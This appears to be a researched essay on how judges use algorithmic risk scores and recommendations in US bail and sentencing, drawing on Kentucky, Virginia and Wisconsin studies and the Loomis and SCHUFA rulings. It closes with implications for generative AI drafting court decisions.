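Judges in a fourth and fifth group could write down a provisional decision before reading one of the two drafts. If the drafts influenced these judges much less, courts would have good evidence for requiring a provisional decision. If the drafts still changed many of their decisions, researchers would have to find out whether the judges changed their minds because the argument was good or because it sounded confident. They could test this by putting a serious legal error in some of the drafts and counting how many judges still followed them.

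## Risk scores and the judges who may overrule them

American courts gave judges computed advice, which they were free to reject, long before chatbots existed. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that by 2019, courts in 28 states used risk scores at sentencing. These tools are far simpler than a language model, but researchers can compare more than a hundred thousand real decisions with the advice the judges received. In one Wisconsin county, they could also see what a judge decided without the advice.

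### One point from "high risk"

From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky scored accused people with twelve yes-or-no questions. Suppose police arrest a man for a minor theft. He has a job and has lived at the same address for years.

| Fact about the man | Points |
|---|---|
| Another criminal case against him is pending | 7 |
| He once missed a court date on a misdemeanour charge | 2 |
| He has a misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
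| He has a history of drug abuse | 2 |
| The other eight answers | 0 |
| **Total** | **13** |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so he is a moderate risk. More than half of his points come from a case in which no court has yet found him guilty. If his employer doesn't answer the phone and a court officer can't verify his income, he gets one more point and becomes a high risk.

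The officer then phoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes. The judge heard the man's risk category but not his score, so could not know that a single unanswered call separated him from a different category.

In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". McKay describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 bail in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

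The legislature's choice of cut-off was a policy decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. To match what judges already did, the legislature would have had to recommend such release for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

Scores like this one are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools with AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court or reoffend than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. At 0.7, the tool puts about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order, so a judge who never overruled it would repeat many mistakes, but it is hard to know which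 scores to overrule.

### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky judges could already get the risk category before a June 2011 law added a recommendation. This let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction by comparing about 131,000 bail decisions made before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for people at low or moderate risk. It did not rise in the same way for people at high risk, who got no recommendation.

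The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the cut-off.

A further test covered people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet the share of them released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

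Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a person in jail would have behaved well outside. After June 2011, a judge could point to the legislature's recommendation. This fits the results, but judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes. Under either explanation, the recommendation changed judges' decisions without changing what they believed about the defendant.

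Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The effect on jail was even smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for people at low and moderate risk rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised it by 37. Many of those who benefited from the recommendation would probably have paid their bail anyway.

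The departures also added a racial gap. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates when their risk was low or moderate. The gap arose mainly because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If every judge had followed the recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

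### Virginia's tick box

Much of the early enthusiasm for risk scores came from simulations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a well-known 2018 simulation in which replacing New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%. But such simulations leave out the judge, who makes the final decision in practice.

Virginia had used advisory scores at sentencing since the early 2000s. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and gave points to the recorded facts, including age, employment and criminal record, that best predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail, so the commission set the cut-off to select the quarter with the lowest scores.

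From July 2002, judges across the state received a cover sheet with the recommended range of sentences. Beneath it was a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the official filling in the form ticked for anyone below the cut-off. The score itself was on a later page. A judge who ignored the tick and sentenced within the usual range still complied with the guidelines and owed nobody an explanation. (A Chinese judge whose sentence triggers a deviation alert may have to justify it to a superior.)

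To test whether the tool's recommendation for diversion affected sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were almost identical except for the recommendation. Offenders with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But courts diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the score's influence appeared to decline over the years.

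Judges had a principled reason for many of their departures from the risk scores. Young people reoffend more often, so they got higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed the tool completely, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. This leniency would look like a mistake if reoffending were the only measure, but the judges may have been applying a legitimate aim of sentencing that the tool was not designed to consider.

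Judges used their freedom to depart from the scores to protect young defendants, but other departures are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparity across the state, but disparity rose in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. It also rose partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

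Prosecutors, rather than judges, made some of these choices. Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and both sides could see the score while they negotiated. The judge still had to approve the sentence but may have played little part in choosing it.

The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that the tool did not reduce incarceration or detectably improve public safety. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study's simulations suggest that strict compliance with the tool would have reduced incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. On that estimate, judges' freedom to depart from the tool's recommendations prevented the reform from achieving its main purpose.

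### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky and Virginia studies can't show what a judge would have decided in a particular kind of case without the advice. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came much closer to showing this. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 first arrest cases. A formula combined the Public Safety Assessment with other information to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

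| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Advice was cash bail, judge chose a signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Advice was a signature, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Someone who looked only at the right-hand column might think that the judge followed the tool three times out of four. But the judge reached the same result as the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its advice. The advice therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 points, or about one decision in eighteen. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the advice, but in the interim data that is the rate for cases where the judge had not seen it.)

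The rate also varied greatly with the type of recommendation. When the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail, the decision went against it 48% of the time, compared with 11% for a signature bond.

#### Did the advice improve decisions?

A judge's mistakes are hard to count. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe whether the person would have behaved well if released on a signature alone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

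Random assignment gets around it. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, of whom 800 would behave well if released on a signature. Nobody knows the 800, but chance makes it about the same in both halves. If the judge releases 600 well-behaved people without the advice and 620 with it, needless cash bail must have fallen from 200 to 180. The fall is 20 whatever the unknown total is:

*change in needless cash bail = well-behaved people released without advice − well-behaved people released with advice*

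In the example, this is 600 − 620 = −20. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Seeing the advice also did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing when to overrule it.

The judge was probably right to be sceptical. The tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, particularly on non-white people. The best rule the researchers found was to show the advice only in extreme cases, where several risk scores were high, and even that would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point.

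Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that all the decisions came from a single judge. They also argue that the study's design may have weakened the tool's influence. The judge saw the advice only in even-numbered cases. Because people like to decide consistently, a judge who has to decide half the cases without the advice may give it less attention in the other half. A judge who saw it in every case might come to rely on it more.

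### What an override rate can't show

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and two judges each overrule it 10 times, so both have an override rate of 10%. The first judge corrects eight of the mistakes and wrongly overrules two good recommendations, which leaves four errors. The second corrects one mistake and overrules nine good recommendations, which leaves 18 errors.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm that released the same proportion of people. It found that when judges overruled the algorithm, 90% did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random. On average, the overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

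The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The worse judges, for instance, gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on defendants' mental health, addiction and finances.

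Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. The Wisconsin trial, in which the judge did better than the tool, also tested the tool's cut-off, which was harsher than the judge's. The two results are compatible because a tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for far too many of them.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Judges may follow a tool because it is accurate, because they would have made the same decision anyway, or because they are afraid to depart from it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk people much more often just before the vote. Their compliance returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. The election made them more compliant,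 with no sign that the advice had become more useful.

An override rate of zero over a long period would still be a warning sign, because even a good score is often wrong. A rate above zero means little unless someone also finds out which recommendations the judge rejected and what happened next.

### When does the score become the decision?

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, ruling that a judge may consider a score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must have other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn of the tool's limits.

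Under *OQ v Land Hessen*, the EU consumer-credit ruling often called SCHUFA after the German agency involved, the score is the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

The case of the man with the unverified job is a useful test of both rulings, though neither governs bail decisions in Kentucky. Suppose his 14th point makes him high risk, and the judge says "flight risk" and sets bail at $5,000.

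Under the *Loomis* test, this order is weak because "flight risk" more or less repeats the label. If the judge adds that the man once missed a court date, the order probably passes, since that fact could justify bail by itself. But the missed date was already on his record when he had 13 points, and the same judge might have released him then. The test checks whether the order contains a sufficient reason, so it would not reveal that an unanswered phone call had changed the result.

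The SCHUFA test depends on how people normally use the score. After the 2011 law, Kentucky judges granted release without money bail to 16% of people with a risk score of 14, and the rate was about 13 percentage points higher just below the cut-off. Crossing the cut-off therefore changed the outcome for at most about one person in eight, and probably fewer, because people just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Most would have faced money bail on either side of the cut-off, so these judges probably did not draw strongly on the score.

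If judges had instead released almost everyone with 13 points and almost nobody with 14, the points table would in effect have decided the man's case. Under the SCHUFA test, the scoring would count as the decision, and he could challenge the missing proof of income directly. That would help him more than arguing about the judge's reasons. He would also need to know how the tool works. Kentucky's table is public, but someone scored by a secret formula may not know which fact to dispute.

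The weakness of the SCHUFA test is that a high rate of agreement doesn't prove influence. The Wisconsin judge agreed with 70% of recommendations without seeing them, and a more accurate tool might match 95% of a judge's decisions without changing any. A court applying the test would need evidence of how the decision-maker decides without the score.

### From scores to chatbots

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. It cites the declining influence of Virginia's tool as a reason to worry less about automation bias. However, the evidence is mostly American.

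Following a risk score saved judges little work, because they still had to consider the case and make the order. Kentucky judges could overrule a recommendation with two words. A generative AI tool that drafts the order can save a judge hours, and rejecting its draft may mean writing a new one. The Kentucky judges' willingness to overrule recommendations is therefore weak evidence that a busy judge would reject a finished draft.

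A judge who receives a score also still has other information about the case, which the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city used to improve on the algorithm. A judge who reads an AI summary instead of the file may never see some of that information. They would still be free to overrule the AI, but would lack facts that could help them decide when to do so.

Albright's finding about blame probably also applies to court-approved AI tools that recommend an outcome, because the judge can point to the recommendation if the decision goes wrong. An ordinary chatbot would offer much less protection, since few judges would want to explain that they had followed ChatGPT.

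Language models also apply cut-offs, but these are harder to see. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts that the Wisconsin tool used and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It chose needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Newer models may do better, but any model that answers such a question has to apply some cut-off. Kentucky's legislature chose its cut-off of 14 points and could have changed it, whereas no public body has chosen how cautious a chatbot should be when a judge asks it whether to grant bail.

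Courts could reuse the Wisconsin design to measure the influence of generative AI. They would have a tool propose an outcome in every suitable case, show the proposal to the judge in a random half, and compare how often the judge's decision matched the proposal in each half. Calculating the 5.6-point increase in Wisconsin did not require knowing which decisions were right, so the same comparison would work for a contract dispute or a pension claim. It would be much harder to establish whether the proposals improved the decisions, because no later event comparable to a missed court date shows that a judge misread a contract.
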